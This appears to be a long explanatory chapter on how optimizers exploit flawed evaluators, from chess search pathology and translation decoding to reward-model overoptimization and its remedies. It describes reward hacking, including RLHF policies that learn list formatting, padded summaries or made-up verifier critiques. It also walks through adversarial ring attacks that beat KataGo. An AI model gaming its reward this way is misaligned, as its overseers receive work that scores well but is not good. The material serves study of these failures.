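When a policy exploits a reward model, it can be hard to tell whether the model is estimating the wrong thing or estimating the right thing poorly, because nobody can write down exactly what makes an answer good. These two problems are easier to separate in older systems that search or learn with an imperfect evaluator. In a board game, for example, the rules determine who has won.

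### Deeper search, worse moves

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game. It looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses an evaluation function, such as a count of the pieces, to estimate how good each resulting position is. It then works backward by the minimax rule, which assumes that the program will choose the move with the highest value and the opponent will choose the one with the lowest. The search is the optimizer and the evaluation function is the evaluator.

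Around 1980, Don Beal and Dana Nau independently found that looking further ahead can make decisions worse. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Pathology*, Beal built a simple model of minimax in which the backed-up values were somewhat less trustworthy than the raw evaluations. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) proves that in an infinite class of game trees, the probability of choosing a correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search deepens, unless the search reaches the end of the game. The proof assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent. As the search deepens, the available moves become more likely to receive the same value, so the program must pick among them at random.

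A small calculation shows how minimax can amplify errors. Suppose every position offers two moves, and the evaluator labels each position as won or lost for the player whose turn it is, with an independent 10% chance of error. The program looks one move ahead:

- If both moves lose, the program must label both resulting positions correctly to see this, so it errs 19% of the time.
- If exactly one move wins, it errs when it mislabels the result of that move and correctly labels the other, which happens 9% of the time.
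- If both moves win, it errs only when it mislabels both results, which happens 1% of the time.

If the results of different moves are independent and the game stays balanced at any length, these cases make up about 38%, 47% and 15% of positions. The overall error rate is then 11.7%, compared with 10% for the evaluator alone. Looking two moves ahead raises it to 14.1%, and four moves ahead to 19.3%.

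The effect also occurs in a playable game. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) analyzes a game that Judea Pearl invented for another purpose. Each square of a board holds a 1 with probability 0.382 and a 0 otherwise. Two players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. If the last square is a 1, the player who moved last wins. The evaluation function counts the remaining 1s, since more of them make a win for the player who moves last more likely.

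Nau then changed only the way the board is filled, creating what he calls an incremental game. Each move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square is a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. Boards that share most of their history therefore tend to have similar prospects. The table gives the probability of a correct choice in games with 14 moves left, when one half of the board wins and the other loses.

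| Moves searched | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

Searching 12 moves ahead in Pearl's game is hardly better than tossing a coin. Searching one move further makes the decision perfect, because counting the 1s is an exact test once only two squares are left. Before that point, decisions get worse as the search deepens, which is especially surprising because deeper searches apply the evaluation function closer to the end of the game, where it is much more accurate. With three moves left, a one-move search is right 94.7% of the time.

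According to Nau, chess and checkers avoid this problem because their positions change gradually. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, so the evaluations at the bottom of the tree are repeated measurements of nearly the same thing, and their errors partly cancel. In the extreme case, where every line of play from a position has the same result and half of all positions are won, looking two moves ahead would cut the 10% error rate in the earlier example to 2.8%. The choice of move wouldn't matter in such a game, but the example shows how similarity between positions can reverse the effect.

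Other researchers have proposed different explanations. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, compared an evaluation function that recognized wins only at the bottom of the tree with one that recognized them at various levels, and found the decline only with the first. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) cites work by Luštrek and colleagues suggesting that a more realistic model of evaluation errors might be enough to eliminate the decline.

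Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, tried to reconcile these accounts. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found that the effect is strongest when there are many possible moves, nearby positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluation function can take only a few distinct values. They also tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found the effect in some situations in all three games. Wilson, Parker and Nau argue in *Error Minimizing Minimax* that even games where deeper search generally helps probably contain parts where it hurts.

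Minimax causes the decline by treating uncertain estimates as exact in a game where their errors don't cancel. The objective in these games is sound, since the player wants to win. The estimates are imperfect, but the same count of 1s supports deep search well in the incremental game. The amount of search matters too, although a player able to search to the end should search more. In Nau's theorem, the decisions only become random, whereas selection by a flawed evaluator can make them worse than random.

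### The most probable translation can be empty

A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. It calculates this word by word, multiplying the probabilities of each word and of a final symbol that ends the translation. A decoder then searches for the translation with the highest probability. The decoder is the optimizer, and the model's probability is the score. There are too many possible translations to list, so decoders commonly use beam search, which ranks partial translations by the model's probabilities instead of a verifier's scores.

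A decoder makes a search error when it misses the highest-scoring translation. A model error occurs when the model gives a worse translation a higher score than a better one. To measure both, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduces a search that always finds the highest-scoring translation. Each added word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one it has found.

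They tested it on translating 2,169 English sentences into German. The table reports BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (keeps one option) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (keeps ten) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the highest-scoring output contained no words. Beam search had hidden this because it failed to find those outputs. Even a beam of 100 missed the highest-scoring output for 53.6% of the sentences, and it took ten times as long as a beam of ten. Yet *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, shows that translation quality peaks at a beam of ten and that wider beams produce translations that are too short.

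A blank translation can score higher than a good one because the probabilities of the words multiply. If a model gives each word of a good 30-word translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0012, so a blank scores higher if the model gives stopping immediately a probability of just 0.002. Beam search with ten options would discard the blank at the first step if ten possible first words were each more probable than 0.002. At the same 0.8 per word, a ten-word translation would have a probability of about 0.11, so a blank would be much less likely to score higher. Stahlberg and Byrne found the same dependence on length. The highest-scoring translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words).

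Prohibiting empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, exact search often chose ones only slightly longer than that minimum. They then fixed the length of each translation, using only the 48% of sentences for which the slower constrained searches finished in time. Once the length was right, exact search did no harm. It scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search, when held to the lengths beam search had chosen, and 37.9 when held to the lengths of the human translations.

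Another common correction divides the log-probability by the translation's length. With this correction, exact search produced translations of about the right length and scored 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the correction does not fix the model's underlying fault, and that an uncorrected system needs just the right number of search errors to work well.

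The size of the problem varied even among these 2019 systems. A larger, highly optimized model scored an empty translation highest for 25.8% of the sentences, about half the main model's rate. The lower rate suggests that the problem comes from a weak estimate, although the two models differed in more than size. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) argues that researchers should evaluate a model separately from its search method, and proposes examining the model's highest-ranked outputs using a search that makes no errors.

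More search exposed a fault that was already there. The fault is probably mainly in the estimate, because a model that accurately predicted how people translate would almost never leave a sentence blank. The objective may also be at fault. Stahlberg and Byrne mention a suggestion that noise in the training data contributes. If one training example in 500 had a blank translation, a model that learned the data perfectly would give blanks a probability of 0.002, which could still exceed that of any particular long translation. In that case the probabilities would be accurate, and the mistake would be to look for the single most probable output.

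### Learning from an inflated estimate

In reinforcement learning, an action's value is the total reward that an agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards counted for less. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After an action a in state s brings an immediate reward r and leads to state s′, the agent updates its estimate Q as follows:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

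The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum is the optimizing step, and the learned function Q is the evaluator.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this maximum tends to be too high. If n actions are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, the largest estimate exceeds the true value on average by

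c = ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1, c is about 0.067. This is the optimizer's curse again, but here the inflated estimate becomes a training target for the preceding state, so the error can spread.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and γ is 0.95. One step before the goal, the right action is worth 1. Two steps before, it is worth 0.95. But if the robot has five equally good actions at the next state, with errors as above, the average target is 0.95 × 1.067 = 1.013. If the same happens one step further back, the target rises to 1.026, while the true value falls to 0.90. Far from the goal, the estimates approach 1.27. Moving away from the goal appears better than moving toward it, even though no error exceeds 0.1 and the errors average zero.

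This is a worst case because it assumes that all actions are equally good at every step. Thrun and Schwartz expected less overestimation in games, where often only a few moves are good, and more in navigation, where many movements lead to places of similar value. Their analysis implies that for a 60-step navigation path with five actions, errors must stay below 0.01 for learning to succeed under unfavorable conditions.

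They tested the theory on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for a collision. With the best-performing type of function approximator, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98. With one of the less successful types, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1.

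Actor-critic methods separate the optimizer from the evaluator more explicitly. An actor network chooses actions, and a critic network estimates their value. Training gradually adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that these adjustments can also cause overestimation. In two simulated tasks, one walking and one hopping, they found that the critic's estimates were clearly higher than the rewards the policy went on to earn. They warn of a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor uses it more, and the next updates reinforce the mistake.

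Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, had proposed learning two estimates and using one to evaluate the action that the other had selected. If their errors are independent, the second estimate has no reason to be high for that particular action. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this reduced overestimation in actor-critic learning but did not remove it, partly because both critics learn from the same stored experience. They therefore used the lower of the two critics' estimates in the training target:

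target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Here a′ is the action that the actor chooses in state s′. If an action's true value is 1 and the critics estimate it at 1.3 and 0.9, the target uses 0.9. In the earlier example with five equally good actions, the estimate was 0.067 too high on average. Choosing the action using the first estimate, then taking the lower of two independent estimates, makes it about 0.005 too low on average.

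Using the lower estimate can therefore introduce the opposite bias, underestimation. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful, since the actor tends to avoid actions with low estimates, which keeps the error from spreading through later policy updates. Taking the minimum also favors states where the estimates vary less. Fujimoto and colleagues combined this with other changes, including updating the actor less often so that the critic's errors could shrink first, and outperformed the best existing methods on all seven simulated control tasks they tried. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) also uses the lower estimate, and limits the KL divergence between successive policies to reduce the critic's error further.

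The reward in these tasks is what the designers want, so the problem is in the value estimates. Repeated maximization turns errors that average zero into a consistent bias. More optimization can make the bias worse, but unlike a frozen reward model, a critic keeps receiving real rewards that can correct its estimates. Thrun and Schwartz therefore suggested giving observed rewards more weight in the updates and relying less on estimates of later values.

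### An opponent that finds the weak positions

KataGo, a leading Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. In ordinary play it is far stronger than people. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, said in July 2026 that people cannot beat AI in an even game (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He went on to win his three-game match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

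A much weaker player can beat the Go program KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it won all 1,000 test games when KataGo used no search. It also won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

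The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, who posts as lightvector, believes that networks trained in this way learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a method that fails when the group loops back on itself.

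People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

More search helped KataGo but did not remove the weakness, and later defences had similar results. Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included some games that start from ring positions. This made it almost immune to the original attacker, but further training restored the attacker's success. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of this defence and two others. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network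 with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the error.

The table shows results for ring attacks against the original KataGo and each defence. The first three rows use one attacker, the next two use another, and each remaining row uses a different one. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own account of the work.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
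|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

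At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on powerful home computers, so search alone is not a practical defence. But more search can help a lot against a particular attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker against the nine-round defender that won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. They also found an attack that doesn't use rings and instead gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it became less effective than the ring attacks as KataGo searched more.

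Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computation, but anticipating new attacks took a lot. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. People saw only subtle differences between the ring attacks and could handle them all about equally well, but a defence the program learned against one often failed against another. Because the vision transformer shared the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its error.

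The attacker, rather than KataGo's own search, seeks out positions that KataGo's network overrates. Training against KataGo's responses mattered more than looking further ahead, since giving the attacker more than 600 visits per move did not help it. KataGo's search helps correct the network's errors because it follows the rules of Go, so it can find a capture that the network failed to foresee. A translation decoder that searches further can use only the model's own probabilities. KataGo has the correct objective, winning, but its estimate of whether it will win is badly wrong in a small class of positions, and its search is too limited to make up for that reliably.

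## Restraining the optimizer or strengthening the evaluator

Developers can deal with an evaluator's errors by limiting how strongly the optimizer optimizes for the score or by making the score harder to exploit. Some do both, improving the evaluator as the optimizer changes. Most of these remedies delay overoptimization without eliminating it, and each reduces useful improvement or requires more computation or human labels.

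### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest remedy is to stop training or drawing samples before the gold reward starts to fall. A developer who stops at the peak gets the highest gold reward that optimizing against that evaluator can produce. But the proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. They have to either measure quality separately, for instance by asking people to rate new answers at intervals, or set a limit in advance. One such limit is the budget of about log(pM) nats that Aouad and colleagues derive from the amount of preference data, but it depends on p, which can't be observed.

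Stopping too early costs less than stopping too late, at least under the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d). If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the formula becomes

R / R_peak = x(1 − log x)

whatever the values of α and β. A policy that stops at half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence, gets 85% of the possible gain. One that goes on to twice the peak distance keeps only 61%.

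A KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy from its starting point. The developer subtracts λ log(π/π₀) from each answer's score, where π is the answer's current probability, π₀ is its probability under the starting policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.2, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.92 points. The policy with the highest average score after the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score before the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At λ = 0.2, if one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

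Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalties with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that none improved the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted like early stopping rather than steering the policy away from the worst exploits. Penalized policies did have higher proxy rewards at the same divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They also noted that PPO already restrains each update, which indirectly slows the policy's drift from its starting point. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

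A penalty strong enough to prevent the decline can also limit how much the policy improves. In the experiments of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a policy trained against a single reward model needed λ = 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, which significantly lowered its final gold reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. It discourages large changes to the policy, even clear improvements. It also helps little if the errors have heavy tails, because a policy can then reach a very high proxy reward with almost no divergence.

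### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any output can become than it was under a trusted distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this design by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. The designer starts with the trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With f = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as f approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

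The guarantee follows from the way the quantilizer scales probabilities. Let P(x) be the probability of output x under the trusted distribution, Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer, and e(x) the size of the evaluator's error on it. The average error under P is c. Discarding all but a fraction f of the probability and scaling up the rest makes an output at most 1/f times as likely, so Q(x) ≤ P(x)/f. Therefore

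average error of the chosen output = Σ Q(x)·e(x) ≤ Σ P(x)·e(x)/f = c/f

In the worst case, all of the evaluator's error falls on the outputs that the quantilizer keeps. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the error averages 0.002 over the trusted distribution. Keeping the top 5% limits the average error to 0.04, and keeping the top 1% limits it to 0.2. Keeping the top 0.2% limits it only to 1, which guarantees nothing because it spans the whole quality range.

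The same argument applies to harm that the score omits altogether. MIRI reports that Taylor showed that a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and that no other strategy with this limit achieves a higher expected score.

Best-of-n also limits how much it favors any output, making it at most n times as likely, but it needs a higher limit than a quantilizer to reach the same average percentile. On average, 1% of the distribution outscores the output chosen by best-of-99. The same is true of a quantilizer that samples from the top 2%, which makes no output more than 50 times as likely. Best-of-n most favors the highest-scoring outputs, where the worst errors often are.

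In the earlier example of a rare flaw, one output in 1,000 was flawed, with a score of 10 and a true value of −5, and best-of-n peaked at an average true value of 1.27. A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of outputs averages 1.18. One that keeps the top 3% averages 1.39, which is better than best-of-n at any n. Keeping the top 1% gives 1.22, because a tenth of those outputs are flawed, and keeping the top 0.1% gives −5, because all of them are. Sampling more outputs to locate the cutoff precisely doesn't change these averages, so a larger computing budget is no longer dangerous in itself. But the average true value still rises and then falls as f, the fraction kept, shrinks.

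Someone also has to supply a distribution on which the evaluator's average error is small. According to *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the assumption is that a teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but not the ones the teacher often commits. If people often make a mistake that the score ignores, a quantilizer based on their behavior may make it up to 1/f times as often as they do.

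A limit on single actions also weakens when an agent takes many of them. If an agent keeps the top 10% of actions at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence can become 10²⁰ times as likely. If it keeps the top 10% of whole plans instead, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

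The limit also applies to good outputs. If the trusted distribution contains a brilliant solution with a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it on each attempt. Those odds may be too low for a system meant to make unusual discoveries.

### A pessimistic way to choose among samples

Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule that limits the influence of high scores without requiring the user to limit the number of samples. For each prompt, it works as follows:

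1. Draw N answers from the policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, (r − τ)/λ) over these answers is 1. Here r is an answer's score and λ is a number that sets how cautious the rule is.
3. Give each answer the weight max(0, (r − τ)/λ). An answer with a weight of 3 should be three times as likely as under the original policy, and an answer that scores below τ should never be chosen.
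4. Go through a batch of answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one more answer drawn from the policy.

Suppose five answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and λ is 0.1. The threshold is 0.55 and the weights are 3.5, 1.5, 0, 0 and 0, so the rule is meant to return the highest-scoring answer 70% of the time and the next one 30% of the time. At λ = 0.3, the probabilities are about 45%, 32%, 18%, 5% and 0%. Best-of-5 would always return the highest-scoring answer.

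Under the pessimistic rule, the weights grow linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty they grow exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the rule can make an answer at most 11 times as likely as before, while a KL penalty of the same strength can make it about 22,000 times as likely. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that earns it a score of 1, and the rest score 0. The flaw would then appear in about 1% of answers under the pessimistic rule and about 96% under the KL penalty.

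The difference comes from how the two methods measure distance from the original policy. Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, in which each answer contributes according to the square of its relative change in probability. This heavily penalizes relying on answers that the original policy rarely gives, where the evaluator's low average error is also least informative.

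For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, their guarantee is

regret ≲ ε√C + λC + ε²/λ

where ε is again the evaluator's error and C the rarity of the better policy's answers. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the best λ is about 0.003, which makes each of the three terms about 0.03. For best-of-n at its best n, the two terms of the corresponding bound were 0.1 each. Huang and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method that only samples and scores answers can do better than the new bound, apart from a constant factor.

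Once N is large enough, the guarantee holds however many more samples the user draws. Results that start out better than the guarantee can still decline as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level. The ideal λ depends on C and ε, which the user generally doesn't know, and a λ that is too small brings back much of the risk of collapse.

The experiments used Phi-3-Mini as the policy and the same four reward models as the earlier comparison. The table gives the pessimistic rule's improvement in accuracy minus that of best-of-8,192, both as a percentage of the policy's own accuracy.

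| Reward model | School math | MMLU, math and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +6.5 | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-RM | +1.5 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-RM | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| ARMO-RM | −0.7 | +4.9 | +5.0 |

On school math, the rule turned a loss of 5.6% with the weakest reward model into a gain of 0.9%. Where best-of-n already worked well, the rule lowered performance by less than one percentage point. But many of the differences were within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues reported results with the best λ for each case, which a user might not find. The tasks also have simple right or wrong answers, which favors best-of-n.

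### Ensembles of reward models

Larger reward models and more comparisons both delay the decline, but a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained model to start from. A developer without one can train several reward models of the same size and combine their scores. If one model overrates an answer, the others' lower scores may reveal the mistake. Some actor-critic methods use the same idea when they take the lower of two critics' estimates.

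*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining reward models' scores. Mean optimization averages them, worst-case optimization takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 2.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and all give another answer 0.7. Mean optimization ranks the first answer higher because it averages 0.8. Both conservative methods rank the second higher, since the models agree on it, while the first answer's lowest score is 0.4 and subtracting half the variance from its average leaves about 0.62.

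Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, most of the reward models had 44 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human judges.

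With best-of-n, neither conservative method showed overoptimization at up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final gold reward exceeded the average for single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Ensembles of four or five members provided most of the benefit.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the conservative methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it without notably reducing performance. With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's scores grew by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their average, but by only about 20% when the policy was penalized for variance. The policy trained on the average had evidently moved toward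 answers that some members overrated, which may explain why the conservative methods helped.

The benefit also held when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so an ensemble adds something beyond size. Fine-tuning a few copies of a model takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger one. However, every member has to score every answer during optimization, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computation as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to reduce these demands, including one shared network with several output layers and a single model made by averaging the weights of several others.

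### The errors that an ensemble shares

An ensemble can only expose errors that its members don't all share. If all five models overrate an answer by two points, the mean and the minimum are both two points too high, and the variance does not change.

Eisenstein and colleagues investigated how different an ensemble's members need to be. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they learned from. For each of three tasks, the researchers fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, like those of Coste and colleagues.

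Eisenstein and colleagues also had to make scores from different models comparable. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so one model may score every answer to a prompt five points higher than another does. That model could then rate an answer badly without supplying the minimum. To prevent this, they added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

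The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary tests, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for each task and size. They differed much more in which outputs they scored highest. On two of the tasks, two models with separate pretraining gave their highest scores to different outputs from a set of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining tended to overrate the same outputs. Reinforcement learning increased the differences in scoring further, as the policy adapted to the particular model scoring it.

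Separate pretraining therefore produced better ensembles. On a task of summarizing online posts, a much larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single 3-billion-parameter model selected it, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90% when an ensemble with separate pretraining did. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores fell most often for policies trained against single reward models and least often for those trained against ensembles with separate pretraining.

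Even those ensembles had errors in common. When the policy was trained to be a helpful assistant, about 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Policies trained on summary quality wrote summaries twice as long, with twice as much copied text. Policies trained on factual accuracy learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers, which makes mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes.

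The likely reason is that the ensemble's members extrapolate in the same way. Models trained on similar data tend to disagree about difficult cases near their training data, so their disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty there. Much farther from that data, they may all continue the same trend and give the same wrong answer with high confidence. An ensemble therefore offers little protection in the region where extremal Goodhart is most dangerous.

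This makes the results of Coste and colleagues look less conclusive, although the two experiments differ in several ways. Coste and colleagues treated a model's preferences as the truth, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained on human preferences and looked for specific exploits. In the second study, a separate language model that had not learned from the same preference data detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model, which had. An ensemble can therefore seem more successful than it is if the model judging it shares its errors.

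### Retraining on the policy's new outputs

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. They collect preferences on the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model, and continue optimizing the policy against it.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose the policy moves a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model in each. A single round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so all k rounds together gain

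R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining over k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward at distance d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round peaks at d = 2.72, with a gold reward of 1.36. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add about 1.88, for a total of 3.24. With four rounds, the policy could also go four times as far before peaking, and its peak reward would be four times the original.

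These figures are probably far too optimistic. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances of successive rounds add up. If both assumptions always held, a developer could gain an unlimited amount over any fixed distance by dividing it into enough rounds. Gao and colleagues recognized that the formula must fail when the rounds become too short, but left the question of when to later work. They also pointed out that retraining does not reduce the losses already included in α, such as those from regressional Goodhart.

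*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Overoptimization tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but the performance gains also shrank. The shrinking gains are evidence against constant coefficients, which would produce the same gain in every round of equal length.

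Restarting each round from the original policy was robust but limited how far optimization could go. Policies initialized in other ways often failed to recover from overoptimization in the early rounds. A better reward model can stop rewarding a bad behavior, but a policy that has already learned it may rarely produce the alternatives it needs to learn from.

Retraining also requires new labels. A developer who can collect 40,000 comparisons could use them all to train one reward model, or divide them among four rounds and begin with a model trained on only 10,000. The later comparisons are more informative because they concern answers the policy now gives, but the policy may already have learned bad behavior that the weaker model rewarded.

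### Looking for the errors first

Developers can deliberately search for a reward model's errors instead of waiting for the policy to find them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that produces responses that one reward model scores higher than an ordinary response but on which two reward models strongly disagree. The researchers take strong disagreement to mean that a response is unfamiliar and probably poor. They pair each of these responses with an ordinary one, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it the same way. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

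The method requires little human labor, since nobody has to judge the new pairs. But it depends on the same signal as an ensemble, so it would be unlikely to find errors that both reward models share, such as a bias toward lists. It could also mislabel an unusual response that is better, which would train the reward model to score good but unfamiliar answers too low.

The failure of one attack also does not show that others would fail. In the Go experiments of Tseng and colleagues, defenders learned to resist known attacks fairly easily, but newly trained attackers kept finding ways to beat them. Adversarial training probably makes exploits harder to find, which helps against an optimizer of limited strength. How much it helps against a stronger one depends on whether the search for errors was at least as thorough as the later optimization.

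### A verifier that improves with its generator

Shao and colleagues tried to keep the optimizer and evaluator in balance when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs. They began with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians grade a sample of generated proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. They trained a verifier to write an analysis of each proof and then predict its grade. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its predicted grade and the mathematicians' grade.

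The verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof a low grade for made-up reasons. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported problems were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the resulting score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted grades stayed equally accurate.

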